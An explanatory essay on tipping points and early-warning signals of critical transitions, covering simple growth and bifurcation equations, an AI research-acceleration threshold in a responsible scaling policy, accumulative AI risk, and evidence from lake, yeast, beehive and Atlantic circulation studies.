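The difference comes from how long each doubling takes. With p = 1, every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time, so infinitely many doublings take forever. With p = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly 2 units in total.

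A value of p just above 1 therefore leads to a completely different long-run outcome from a value of 1, but the two curves are close early on, only about 6 percent apart at t = 1. Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate from several years of real data, so such data are unlikely to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

The equation leaves out the things that would stop any real quantity from becoming infinite. Faster researchers still have to wait for chips, power stations and long training runs. If a tenth of the work cannot go any faster, research as a whole can speed up at most tenfold, however quickly AI does the rest. New ideas may also become harder to find, which would lower p, and companies or governments may decide to slow down.

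These limits remove the infinity, but they may leave a very steep slope. Suppose p = 1.5 and A cannot exceed 100, so we multiply the rate of progress by (1 − A/100). The slope then rises from about 1 at the start to a maximum of 186 when A is 60. A developer who used the initial slope to decide how long to wait between tests would underestimate the maximum slope by a factor of almost 190.

### A threshold for automated research

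The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets a threshold for this feedback. A model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if the speed of progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, with further acceleration likely to follow.

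Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. In the policy's example, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. The comparison is with both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough, because twice the research effort may not bring twice the progress.

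The simple equation gives some idea of how much warning such a threshold might provide. For any p above 1, the proportional growth rate doubles halfway to the time when A becomes infinite, at t = 5 for p = 1.1 and at t = 1 for p = 1.5. It doubles again halfway through the remaining time. A company that needs several months of results to confirm the first doubling uses up part of that time. The policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling, but this requires a forecast that the early data may not support.

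Anthropic acknowledges that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on analysis and argument, and admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It is also difficult to tell whether automation caused a doubling of progress when a company is hiring staff and buying chips at the same time. The policy suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding precautions, might be sensible. These would help, because a threshold defined by full automation or doubled progress leaves little safety margin if the feedback is already strong.

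### Many small harms

A society might also collapse without any single large cause. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The "decisive" route is a sudden disaster caused by a superintelligent system. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms weaken institutions, markets and trust until an event that society could once have withstood triggers an irreversible collapse.

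Her example is a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, insecure household devices have given criminals new ways to attack infrastructure, and automation has put many people out of work. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Already unstable markets crash, distrust hampers the emergency response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

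Harms that are each repairable could become irreversible together, and a system that checked each harm separately would not detect this. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a society can repair 10 units of damage a month, but each unit of unrepaired damage reduces that capacity by 0.1. At 9 units of new damage a month, it keeps up indefinitely. At 11 units, the backlog grows to about 21 units in a year, and capacity falls to about 7.9. Returning to 9 units a month would then not stop the backlog from growing, because the society can no longer repair even that much.

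Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is much stronger evidence that disruption spreads than that recovery would be impossible. Connections also let unaffected regions send help, and most of the systems the pandemic disrupted did recover.

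Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that taking the interactions seriously makes it possible to monitor the right things, such as compounding effects and early signs of instability. This is a reasonable research programme, though she leaves open how to set the critical thresholds for these monitors. Until someone sets them, the hypothesis is hard to test, because any run of bad events or any quiet period could be read as harm building up.

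*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a more specific mechanism, in which harms from AI could reduce a society's capacity to deal with further harms. Unemployment and inequality might cause unrest that weakens the state, repeated emergencies might exhaust hospitals and governments, and disinformation might prevent agreement on what to do. Wealthy people who use private services might notice the damage too late to act. Bales describes the route from there to a permanent catastrophe as speculative and argues only that it is plausible enough to investigate.

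Interactions can also reduce harm. Bales notes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. In the calculation above, this would be like a backlog that raises the capacity for repair. Whether society has a threshold of this kind depends on whether the interactions that increase harm are stronger than those that reduce it. Measuring how quickly society recovers from each incident is more useful here than counting incidents, since a count can't show which effect is stronger.

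## How slower recovery can reveal an approaching threshold

An observer may be able to detect a threshold before the system crosses it by measuring critical slowing down. A short calculation shows why recovery slows and how the slowing relates to steepness.

### A valley that flattens out

The simplest equation for a system that tips as the lake does is

dx/dt = r + x²,

where x is the state of the system and r is the control parameter, which rises slowly towards a threshold at r = 0. The system is at rest wherever r + x² = 0. While r is negative, there are two such points: the valley floor at −√(−r) and the ridge at √(−r). As r rises they approach each other, and at r = 0 they meet and disappear.

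Suppose a disturbance moves the system a small distance u from the valley floor. Substituting x = −√(−r) + u into the equation gives

du/dt = −2√(−r) · u + u².

If u is small, u² is negligible, and the distance shrinks at the recovery rate k = 2√(−r). At r = −1, k is 2 and a disturbance halves in about 0.35 units of time. At r = −0.01, k is 0.2 and halving takes about 3.5 units. At the threshold, k is zero.

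The same square root determines the steepness. When r rises slightly, the valley floor moves by 1/(2√(−r)) per unit of r. This equals 1/k, so in this equation the steepness grows as the recovery rate k falls.

An observer who cannot deliberately disturb the system can often use the small random pushes it already receives. When recovery is slow, one push has not faded before the next arrives, so the fluctuations grow larger and successive measurements become more alike. The usual early-warning signals are therefore rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the correlation between successive measurements. For independent random pushes of strength σ, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives a variance of σ²/(2k) and an autocorrelation of e^(−kΔ) between measurements a time Δ apart. The table uses Δ = 1.

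| r | Recovery rate | Change in x per unit of r | Autocorrelation | Variance compared with r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 2 times |
| −0.04 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 5 times |
| −0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.82 | 10 times |

### Measuring steepness without taking a step

Suppose the risk of harm rises by 0.01 for each unit of x. The slope of the risk with respect to r is then 0.005 at r = −1 and 0.05 at r = −0.01, and no finite L bounds it all the way to the threshold. The engineer had to change the motor's speed to measure a slope, but an operator here can leave r alone and calculate the slope from how the system recovers after small disturbances. In principle, this signal measures the local steepness that a guarantee has to bound.

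But it measures the steepness only at the present setting. At r = −1, raising r by 1 would move the valley floor by 1 and bring the system to the threshold, but extrapolating from the slope of 0.5 gives a move of only 0.5.

A series of measurements can give a better estimate of the distance to the threshold. In this equation k² = −4r, so the square of the recovery rate falls linearly as r rises, reaching zero at the threshold. An operator who measures k = 2 at one setting and k = 1.8 after raising r by 0.19 can extend the line through the two values of k² and correctly find that the threshold is another 0.81 away. Extending a line through the values of k instead would give 1.71, more than twice the true distance.

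Even the right formula is accurate only near the threshold. In the lake equation, with the same values as before, the clear state disappears at a nutrient inflow a of 0.66. Recovery does slow before that point, but most of the slowing happens close to it. The recovery rate is 1 with no inflow and still 0.93 at a = 0.5, then falls to 0.72 at 0.6 and 0.42 at 0.645. A manager who measured the rate at a = 0.3 and a = 0.5, then extended a straight line through the squares of those rates to zero, would expect the threshold at about 1.9, nearly three times the true value.

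Slower recovery doesn't always mean a steeper slope, either. For a system with one state variable, the slope is the direct effect of the control parameter on dx/dt, divided by the recovery rate. In the two equations above, the direct effect is always 1. In dx/dt = rx − x², it is x. For positive r, this system settles at x = r and recovers at the rate r. As r falls to zero, so does the recovery rate, but the state declines in a straight line with a slope of 1. The models of honeybee colonies that Proverbio and colleagues analysed have a threshold of this type, where a healthy colony shrinks continuously to zero as more foragers die. Critical slowing down can therefore precede a change that satisfies a Lipschitz condition, so it isn't proof that a jump is coming.

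### Which kinds of tipping produce the signal

Bifurcation is the only one of the four ways of tipping that usually slows recovery, because it is the only one in which the valley flattens. If random disturbances tip a system under constant conditions, its recovery rate is the same just before it tips as it was years earlier. For the same reason, a single large shock gives no warning.

The recovery rate may still be a useful measure of vulnerability to both. In the equation dx/dt = r + x², the distance from the stable state to the unstable state, beyond which the system tips, is 2√(−r), which is also the recovery rate. If the system recovers a tenth as fast, a push a tenth as large is therefore enough to tip it, though slow recovery can't reveal when a push will come.

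A system can tip without losing stability if conditions change too fast for it to follow. In the example by Ashwin and colleagues, the ball's recovery rate is the same whether or not the moving valley floor leaves it behind. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated systems that tip through a bifurcation with ones that tip because conditions change too fast. The standard signals, autocorrelation and variance, rose as expected before bifurcations. In the simulations of rate-induced tipping, they sometimes rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that didn't, so they were little help in distinguishing the two. An indicator that also takes account of how outside conditions are changing worked better, but an observer has to know or measure those changes.

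Recovery does not slow before a step that is built into the environment. If a motor's cooling switches off at 1,150 rpm, the motor recovers from small disturbances at 1,149 rpm just as it did at 1,100. Nor does a vehicle recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a cliff. Critical slowing down can warn of a jump caused by the system's own weakening feedbacks, but the worst cases for the guarantee by Plaut and colleagues include jumps with any cause.

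Even before a bifurcation, the signal depends on timing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen state two conditions: the random pushes must vary much faster than the system recovers, and the system must recover much faster than the control parameter moves towards the threshold. The second condition becomes harder to meet as the system nears the threshold. At r = −0.01, the recovery time, 1/k, is 5 units. If r rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the system reaches the threshold in 10 units, or two recovery times, which is far too short to estimate an autocorrelation. If r rises a hundred times more slowly, the observer has 200 recovery times.

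Noise may also make the system tip sooner. With σ = 0.05, the typical fluctuation at r = −0.01 is about 0.08, and the ridge is only 0.2 away. Random pushes will then probably carry the system over the ridge before r reaches zero, unless r is rising fast.

### From measurements to a warning

In practice, an analyst removes the trend from a series of measurements, calculates the variance and autocorrelation within a moving window, and tests whether they rise over time. The choice of detrending method, window, or test can create a false signal or hide a real one.

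If a trend remains in the data, successive values resemble each other because they lie on the same slope. Measurements that rise in a straight line have an autocorrelation near 1 even in a system that recovers instantly. But a very flexible trend line also follows the slow fluctuations the analyst is looking for, so subtracting it removes them. Regular cycles cause a similar problem. In Batt, Eason and Garmestani's *Time scale of resilience loss* (2019), which analyses algae measurements taken every five minutes in two lakes, the autocorrelation peaked at intervals of exactly one day. The researchers therefore fitted and removed daily waves as well as a straight line. They also took logarithms, since a quantity's variance often increases simply because the quantity has grown.

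A longer window gives more precise estimates of autocorrelation, but it can mix old data from a stable period with new data from an unstable one. If the true autocorrelation is 0.5, an estimate from 28 daily values has a standard error of about 0.16, so it is hard to tell 0.5 from 0.7 using a single window. Because the window includes past data, the statistics can also stay high for weeks after the system has recovered.

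The interval between measurements matters because autocorrelation depends on kΔ. Suppose k falls from 2 to 0.2. At an interval of 0.1, the autocorrelation rises only from 0.82 to 0.98. At an interval of 10, it rises from almost zero to 0.14. The change is much clearer at an interval of 1, where it rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The interval mattered less in Batt and colleagues' lake data, where the gap in autocorrelation between the two lakes widened sharply at about the same date whether they used values for five minutes, an hour, a day or two days.

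Variance and autocorrelation can each rise even when recovery hasn't slowed. If the random disturbances double in strength, perhaps because the weather becomes stormier, the variance quadruples but the autocorrelation stays the same. The autocorrelation rises if the disturbances start to last longer. An increase in both is therefore better evidence of slower recovery than an increase in only one, though longer-lasting disturbances can raise both.

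The choice of what to measure can matter more than the choice of statistic. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a measurement that mixes the weakening part of a system with a stable part. If the stable part recovers at a constant rate of 2 and adds ten times the variance that the weakening part has at r = −1, then by r = −0.01 the total variance has risen 1.8-fold and the autocorrelation is 0.48. Measuring the weakening part alone would show a tenfold rise in variance and an autocorrelation of 0.82. Both statistics of the mixed measurement still rise towards their limits at the threshold, but the observer may notice much too late. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that, for a system with inertia, the variance of its position grows without limit near the threshold while the variance of its speed doesn't change.

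The last step is to test the trend. Proverbio and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of dates and subtracts the share in which the statistic fell from the share in which it rose. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. An ordinary significance test can be badly misleading here, because a 28-day window moved forward by one day keeps 27 of its 28 values. One chance run of high values therefore affects dozens of consecutive results and looks like a trend. A safer test is to simulate many series from a system with a constant recovery rate, process them the same way and see how often they produce a τ at least as high.

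The record must also be long enough. Proverbio and colleagues simulated a declining bee colony and found significant trends with 10,000 days (about 27 years) of data, but concluded that reliable detection needs longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* points out that faster change affects detection in two ways, by shortening the record and by altering how the system behaves before the collapse.

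### Yeast and algae in the laboratory

Laboratory populations allow the cleanest tests because researchers can hold conditions constant and repeat the experiment. *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point (2012)* reports one such test with budding yeast. The cells break down sugar cooperatively, so a dense population can thrive in conditions where a sparse one dies out. The researchers diluted the cultures regularly, which acts like a death rate, and used many replicate populations to map the stable density and the density below which a population collapses. Closer to the threshold, smaller disturbances could cause a collapse, and fluctuations became larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

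*Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability* reports that a dense population survived at a dilution factor of 1,400 and died out at 1,600. Using a fitted model, the paper estimates the threshold at roughly 1,505. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter showed the earlier results in a public lecture, *Early Warnings of Big Changes in Ecosystems* (Carpenter, 2016). In his graph, the duration of the fluctuations was almost flat up to a dilution factor of about 1,000 and then rose sharply. As in the lake equation, there was hardly any warning during much of the approach to the threshold.

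Carpenter also described an experiment that measured recovery directly. Researchers grew cyanobacteria (blue-green algae) under increasingly intense light, which harms them, and gave them a small shock at each stage. Recovery slowed steadily until, after the sixth shock, the population didn't recover at all. This method avoids many of the statistical problems above because it doesn't rely on natural fluctuations. But it requires disturbing the system on purpose, which may itself cause the collapse near the threshold.

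### A lake pushed slowly over the edge

A test in a whole lake is harder to control but closer to practice. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues used two small lakes in Michigan, Peter Lake and Paul Lake, which were one lake until people built an earth dike across it. Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, while adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish, dominated Paul Lake. The researchers left Paul Lake alone for comparison.

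Peter Lake started with about 39 adult bass. The researchers added 12 in 2008 and 30 in 2009, and the bass then produced more than a thousand young. The small fish began to hide and were gradually eaten, larger water fleas became more common, and plankton and algae levels swung up and down. By about 18 August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake in its small fish numbers, plankton and algae.

Carpenter and colleagues calculated the signals from the preceding 28 days of daily measurements of chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae. They had tried windows from 14 to 42 days, and those shorter than about 20 gave noisy results. In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and early 2010, and the recovery rate was close to zero from 4 to 29 July 2009 and again in a period ending in late July 2010. The July 2009 period began more than 13 months before the lakes became alike. Paul Lake,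 which had the same weather, showed no comparable pattern. The difference between the lakes was new, because chlorophyll had varied slightly less in Peter Lake than in Paul Lake in the three years before the experiment.

The comparison lake and the agreement between several signals make this strong evidence that the slowing was real. The evidence that the signals gave advance warning is weaker, because they appeared while the food web was already changing. They came long before the change was complete, but the experiment couldn't show whether anyone could still have stopped the change. Conditions were also unusually good, with a slow push, frequent measurements and a nearly identical lake next door. Carpenter and colleagues say they designed the experiment to maximize the chance of success.

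### An alarm that people acted on

The same group then tested whether warnings of algal blooms come early enough to be useful. In 2014 they added nutrients to Peter Lake every day and continued despite the warnings. According to Carpenter, the warnings began in late June, 20 to 40 days before a large bloom.

In 2015 the researchers planned to stop adding nutrients when the signals crossed preset limits. They wrote the rule months beforehand and programmed it into the computer so that they couldn't adjust it later. The rule required alarms in both chlorophyll and phycocyanin, a pigment specific to cyanobacteria. The alarms used quickest detection, a method developed during the Cold War to spot incoming missiles. The researchers began adding nutrients on 1 June, the conditions for stopping were met by 25 June, and they stopped on 29 June. Phycocyanin began to fall the next day.

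*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings (2017)*, a study led by the environmental scientist Michael Pace, reports that Peter Lake soon resembled the untreated lake, while a third lake that continued to receive nutrients had a large bloom. This is the best evidence so far that people can act on critical slowing down in time, at least when they control the cause and can remove it at once.

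Batt and colleagues analysed chlorophyll readings from the same summer and found that chlorophyll in Peter Lake peaked between about 9 and 19 June and was already low when the nutrients stopped. Stopping the nutrients therefore can't explain the whole decline in algae, although it fits the fall in phycocyanin well. The quick recovery also doesn't show that the lake was near a tipping point. If algae simply grow when nutrients are plentiful and decline when they are scarce, stopping the supply would have worked without any threshold.

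Pace would prefer to rely less on early warnings. In *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* (2017), he told Samarrai that it would be better to keep nutrients low from the start so that blooms don't occur. Carpenter makes a similar case in his lecture, saying that by the time the signals appear, the system has already lost much of its ability to recover.

A larger set of experiments suggests how much notice a manager might get. *Early warning signals precede cyanobacterial blooms in multiple whole‐lake experiments* covers six cases in which researchers added nutrients to a lake for a season. Blooms followed in five, and each time at least one signal appeared 1 to 57 days before chlorophyll peaked. An earlier conference summary, *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* (Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues, 2017), had reported one miss and a range of 1 to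 61 days, so the results depend somewhat on the analysis. Success is also easier when only one of several signals has to appear. If six independent signals each had a 10 percent chance of going off in a season without a bloom, at least one would do so 47 percent of the time. With 57 days' notice, a water company could reduce the inflow of nutrients or arrange another supply, but with one day it could do little more than warn swimmers.

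## Missed transitions and false alarms

Slower recovery is a useful warning only if the system can tip in a way that slows its recovery, the slowing can be measured with the available data, and the signal distinguishes systems that are about to tip from those that are not. Proverbio and colleagues separated these three conditions in their November 2026 study of honeybees and tested them all on the same system. The lake and yeast experiments mostly answered the question of whether the slowing can be measured. Judging whether the signals predict tipping requires records of systems that did not tip just as much as records of systems that did.

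### Ten beehives

An individual bee's health can probably tip. Proverbio and colleagues took a published diagram of the influences on a bee's health and noted only whether each one helps or harms. The diagram contains self-reinforcing loops. For example, pathogens weaken a bee's defences, which lets the pathogens multiply. Such loops make two stable states possible. But every reliable measurement of a bee's health kills the bee, so nobody can watch its recovery slow down.

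A colony is easier to follow, and its recovery should slow as more foragers die. Proverbio and colleagues tested how much data it takes to detect this slowing by simulating a colony at ten death rates and checking whether variance and autocorrelation rose from each rate to the next. With a year of data at each rate, they found no lasting significant trend, however often they measured. Significant trends appeared with about 1,600 days of data at each rate, provided the measurements were less than 100 days apart. Collecting that much data from a single colony as it passed through all ten rates would take about 44 years, but parasitic mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

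The real data came from ten hives in northern Italy in 2018. Researchers treated five of the colonies against mites, and all five survived. Four of the five untreated colonies collapsed. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes from August to November. Healthy bees keep the hive near 35 °C in summer, so temperature is an indirect sign of a colony's strength, but it proved unreliable. In some hives the temperature stayed stable while the number of bees fell, and in others it fell while the number of bees held steady.

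Proverbio and colleagues scored each indicator by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The AUC is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen collapsed colony shows a stronger signal than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect indicator scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, measurements every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
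| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the colonies that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but similar rises occurred in colonies that survived. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature, which a beekeeper could look for without any theory of tipping points.

Proverbio and colleagues also turned the temperature trend into an alarm, with a threshold chosen to suit these same hives. With daily averages, the alarm went off in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six survivors. With the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten. They suggest that an imperfect alert a month early could still help a beekeeper act in time, but if the alarm goes off in every hive, the beekeeper might as well treat them all without waiting for it.

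Ten hives are too few to show how well the signals work in general. All four collapses were in untreated hives, so the data can hardly separate signs of collapse from signs of mites. Hive temperature was also strongly autocorrelated from the start, which left little room for autocorrelation to rise further.

### Transitions without a warning

Chance disturbances can tip a system whose recovery has not slowed at all. They can also tip a system after its recovery has begun to slow, cutting the warning short. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen call this a "race against the clock", because measuring the slowing takes time, while the expected wait for a chance transition shrinks as the threshold gets closer.

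In the equation dx/dt = r + x², with random pushes of strength 0.05, the average wait before the pushes tip the system is, by a standard approximation, about 80,000 units of time at r = −0.04, 450 at r = −0.02 and 90 at r = −0.01. If a reliable estimate of autocorrelation takes 100 recovery times, an observer needs 250 units at r = −0.04, about 350 at r = −0.02 and 500 at r = −0.01. There is ample time for the estimate at −0.04, barely enough at −0.02 and far too little at −0.01.

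Some collapses give no early warning, even with unlimited data. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, modelled a predator that eats adult prey but not juveniles. The predator population collapses when its death rate reaches about 0.553. The researchers simulated 60,000 units of time at each death rate leading up to that point and calculated two warning signals, variation and autocorrelation, from the last 50,000. When random disturbances hit the adult prey, or hit juveniles, adults and predators equally, neither signal gave any warning in any group. When the disturbances hit the juveniles, a warning appeared only in the number of juveniles, not in the predator population.

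This happens because the valley flattens in only one direction, which in this model corresponds almost entirely to the number of juveniles. A push in any other direction sends the ball up a side that is still steep, so it rolls back quickly. People who monitor fish stocks often count only the mature fish and could easily miss this signal. Boerlijst and colleagues found three silent collapses in published ecological models, two in this model and one in a more complex one. This suggests that such collapses are not extremely rare, but nobody knows how common they are in nature.

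Most real measurements mix several directions. In the earlier example, a stable part of the system contributed ten times as much variance as the weakening part at r = −1. If the observer could measure the weakening part alone, an alarm set for a 50 percent rise in variance would go off at r = −0.44. With the mixture, it goes off at r = −0.024, when the system has covered almost 98 percent of the distance to the threshold. At r = −0.01, an observer who estimates the remaining distance from the variance, unaware of the stable part, will conclude that 30 percent remains, when the true figure is 1 percent. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen therefore warn against treating the absence of a clear signal as evidence that a threshold is far away.

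A single snapshot of many parts of a system can replace a long record, but the obvious warning sign, a rise in variance across the parts, may not appear. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated linked elements on 40 networks. When they weakened the links until elements began to tip, the variance tended to fall instead, because weaker links also reduced the permanent differences between well-connected and poorly connected elements.

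Subtracting each element's own baseline mostly solved the problem. The corrected variance steepened detectably before the transition in at least 85 percent of the networks under eight of the ten conditions tested, and in 60 percent under the worst. When weakening links caused the transition, the uncorrected variance did so in at most 20 percent of the networks. These hit rates come from runs that led up to a transition, so they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. The correction also requires a baseline measured when the system was far from its threshold.

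A cascade can shorten the warning. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, studied a slow system that drives a faster one. Suppose outside conditions worsen over a century until the slow system passes its threshold, and it then takes five years to reach its new state. If only that movement pushes the fast system towards its own threshold, the fast system's recovery shows no useful trend until the movement begins. An observer who monitors only the fast system therefore gets at most five years' notice.

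Their forecasts lost skill quickly as they tried to predict further ahead, even without a cascade and in an idealized model with steadily changing conditions and the correct formula for extrapolation. They also point out that if a system has two thresholds in a row, the trend before the nearer one gives no reliable estimate of where the farther one lies.

### Warnings without a transition

Recovery can slow for reasons unrelated to a threshold. Wagner and Eisenman (2015), in *False alarms*, simulated the loss of sea ice in an idealized climate model with no bifurcation, where the retreat doesn't speed up as the ice disappears. The autocorrelation of the summer ice area rose anyway, while its variance fell.

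A simple equation shows how this can happen. Let T be the amount by which a surface is warmer than normal, C its heat capacity, b the rate at which it loses extra heat, and F an extra supply of heat:

C · dT/dt = −bT + F.

The recovery rate is b/C. If open water replaces thin ice, the surface can store more heat, so C rises and recovery slows. But a constant F still eventually warms the surface by F/b, whatever the value of C, so the response is as steep as before. If F instead varies at random, the variance of T is proportional to 1/(bC), so doubling C halves both the recovery rate and the variance.

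An analyst who required both statistics to rise would have avoided this false alarm. That rule is sensible but not sufficient, because Wagner and Eisenman also describe a mechanism that raises both when no threshold is near. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always produce early-warning signals but never undergo a critical transition.

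Other signals correctly show that a system is becoming more sensitive, but the change ahead is harmless. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi et al., 2013) reports slower recovery before gradual changes as well as abrupt ones, and recommends treating slower recovery as a general sign of declining stability. This fits its use as a measure of local steepness, though the sea-ice example shows that even the link to steepness can fail.

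Conditions may also turn back before reaching a real threshold. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a system whose conditions worsened and then improved. Just before the turn, the recovery rate was falling, and extrapolating its trend predicted a transition that never came. When they mixed runs that turned back in time with runs that didn't, forecasts were much less accurate than under steadily worsening conditions. It seems harsh to call such a warning false, particularly if people caused the improvement. The researchers at Peter Lake stopped adding nutrients in response to their alarm and may have prevented a large bloom, but a record of only alarms and blooms would make the alarm look false.

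*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that prices became more variable before every known crash it examined, but did not show the slower recovery that the theory of critical slowing down requires. Seven other strong rises in variability were not followed by a crash, and the study found signs that false alarms were becoming more common. It offers no way to predict the date of a crash from a rise in variability.

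### A test on nine lakes

*Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems* (Gsell et al., 2016) applied four indicators to five freshwater systems. All five had changed suddenly, so the study could not measure false alarms, which would have required systems that did not tip. Most of the systems showed some signal, in a few cases long in advance, but the indicators seldom agreed. An analyst who didn't already know the outcome would have had to decide which indicator to rely on.

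O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, searched plankton records from nine well-studied lakes for shifts that behaved like tipping. To qualify, a shift had to be sudden both over time and in response to the environment, with two distinct states and signs of hysteresis. Each lake had one record for plant plankton and one for animal plankton, and only four of these 18 records contained a qualifying shift. This result is consistent with the Danish and American survey that found no sign of two stable states in the algae of 902 lakes.

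They then tested the signals on 44 series that led up to a transition and 242 that did not. To give every method its best chance, they first chose the data processing that worked best on the transitions. The table shows their estimates for two versions of EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions, one with rescaled training data and one without. It also shows their estimates for the single statistic with the best balance of hits and false alarms, which combines several plankton series.

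| Method | Data | Transitions detected | False alarms where none occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, unscaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, scaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |
| Best combined statistic | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Best combined statistic | Yearly | 70% | 48% |

A device that raised an alarm at random 80 percent of the time would detect 80 percent of the transitions, so a hit rate of 92 percent is only 12 points better than chance. With yearly data, the same network raised more alarms where no transition occurred than where one did. The combined statistic did best, at 22 points better than chance on yearly data, but it would still raise false alarms for about half of all stable lakes.

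O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in the unscaled network if missing a transition is worse than intervening needlessly. But at these rates, acting on its predictions would mean intervening almost all the time.

The study may understate how well the signals work, for two reasons. The researchers had to infer from the records which shifts involved true tipping, which they call a best guess, so some series may be mislabeled. They also used single kinds of plankton to represent a whole lake, and as the silent collapses show, the signal may be in a different species. But a lake manager usually faces the same uncertainties, so the results are a fair guide to how the methods would perform in practice.

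### Choosing records because they collapsed

Much of the evidence for early-warning signals comes from records of past collapses, because researchers look for warnings where something went wrong. Boettiger and Hastings argue in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that choosing records this way biases the results.

Suppose an innocent person has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the evidence in a court case. The prosecutor's fallacy is to conclude that a person who matches has only a one-in-a-million chance of being innocent. In a country of 50 million people, about 50 innocent people would match. The corresponding mistake with tipping points is to find a signal before most collapses and conclude that most signals are followed by a collapse.

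Studying only systems that collapsed can also produce a false sign of lost stability. Suppose a system always returns to rest at a rate of 0.2 a day, so its stability never changes, and it tips when random pushes carry it four times as far from rest as a typical fluctuation. It is very unlikely to cover that distance in a single day, so it usually drifts away from rest over several days before it collapses. On the five days before the collapse, it is on average 1.5, 1.8, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.3 typical fluctuations from rest. The expected variance over the last 28 days, calculated without removing any trend, is about twice the normal value. A researcher who gathered only such records would find rising variance before the collapses and could easily mistake it for a loss of stability.

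In an early notebook entry, *prosecutor's fallacy initial look*, Boettiger (2012) simulated a system with two stable states 1,000 times without moving it towards a threshold. The system collapsed by chance in 129 runs. Trends in the variance ranged from a steady fall to a steady rise, both in the runs that collapsed and in those that survived. A test based on fitting explicit models found no warning in the collapsed runs, which was correct because their stability had never declined. In the published study, Boettiger and Hastings report that common statistics gave too many false positives in systems that had tipped by chance alone.

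An example with invented percentages shows how this would distort an archive. Suppose the variance rises strongly in 60 percent of the 129 collapsed runs and in 20 percent of the 871 others. Someone who studies only the collapses finds 77 warnings and reports a hit rate of 60 percent. The full set contains another 174 warnings that no collapse followed. Of all 251 warnings, only 31 percent came before a collapse, and none was caused by an approaching threshold.

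Experiments with a comparison group avoid the problem because the researchers choose the systems before they know the outcome. This is a good reason to give the experiment at Peter and Paul Lakes more weight than a larger number of historical collapses. For existing records, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends using an explicit model instead of relying on a rise in variance alone, which may have other causes. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* treats the signals in general as a reason to investigate further, not as predictions.

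### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known forecast from these methods concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and cold water back south at depth. Continuous direct measurements began only in 2004, so *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) used sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic since 1870 instead. The variance and autocorrelation of these temperatures had both increased. The paper fitted a model to the record, assuming that the circulation was moving steadily towards a fold, and estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95 percent range of 2025 to 2095.

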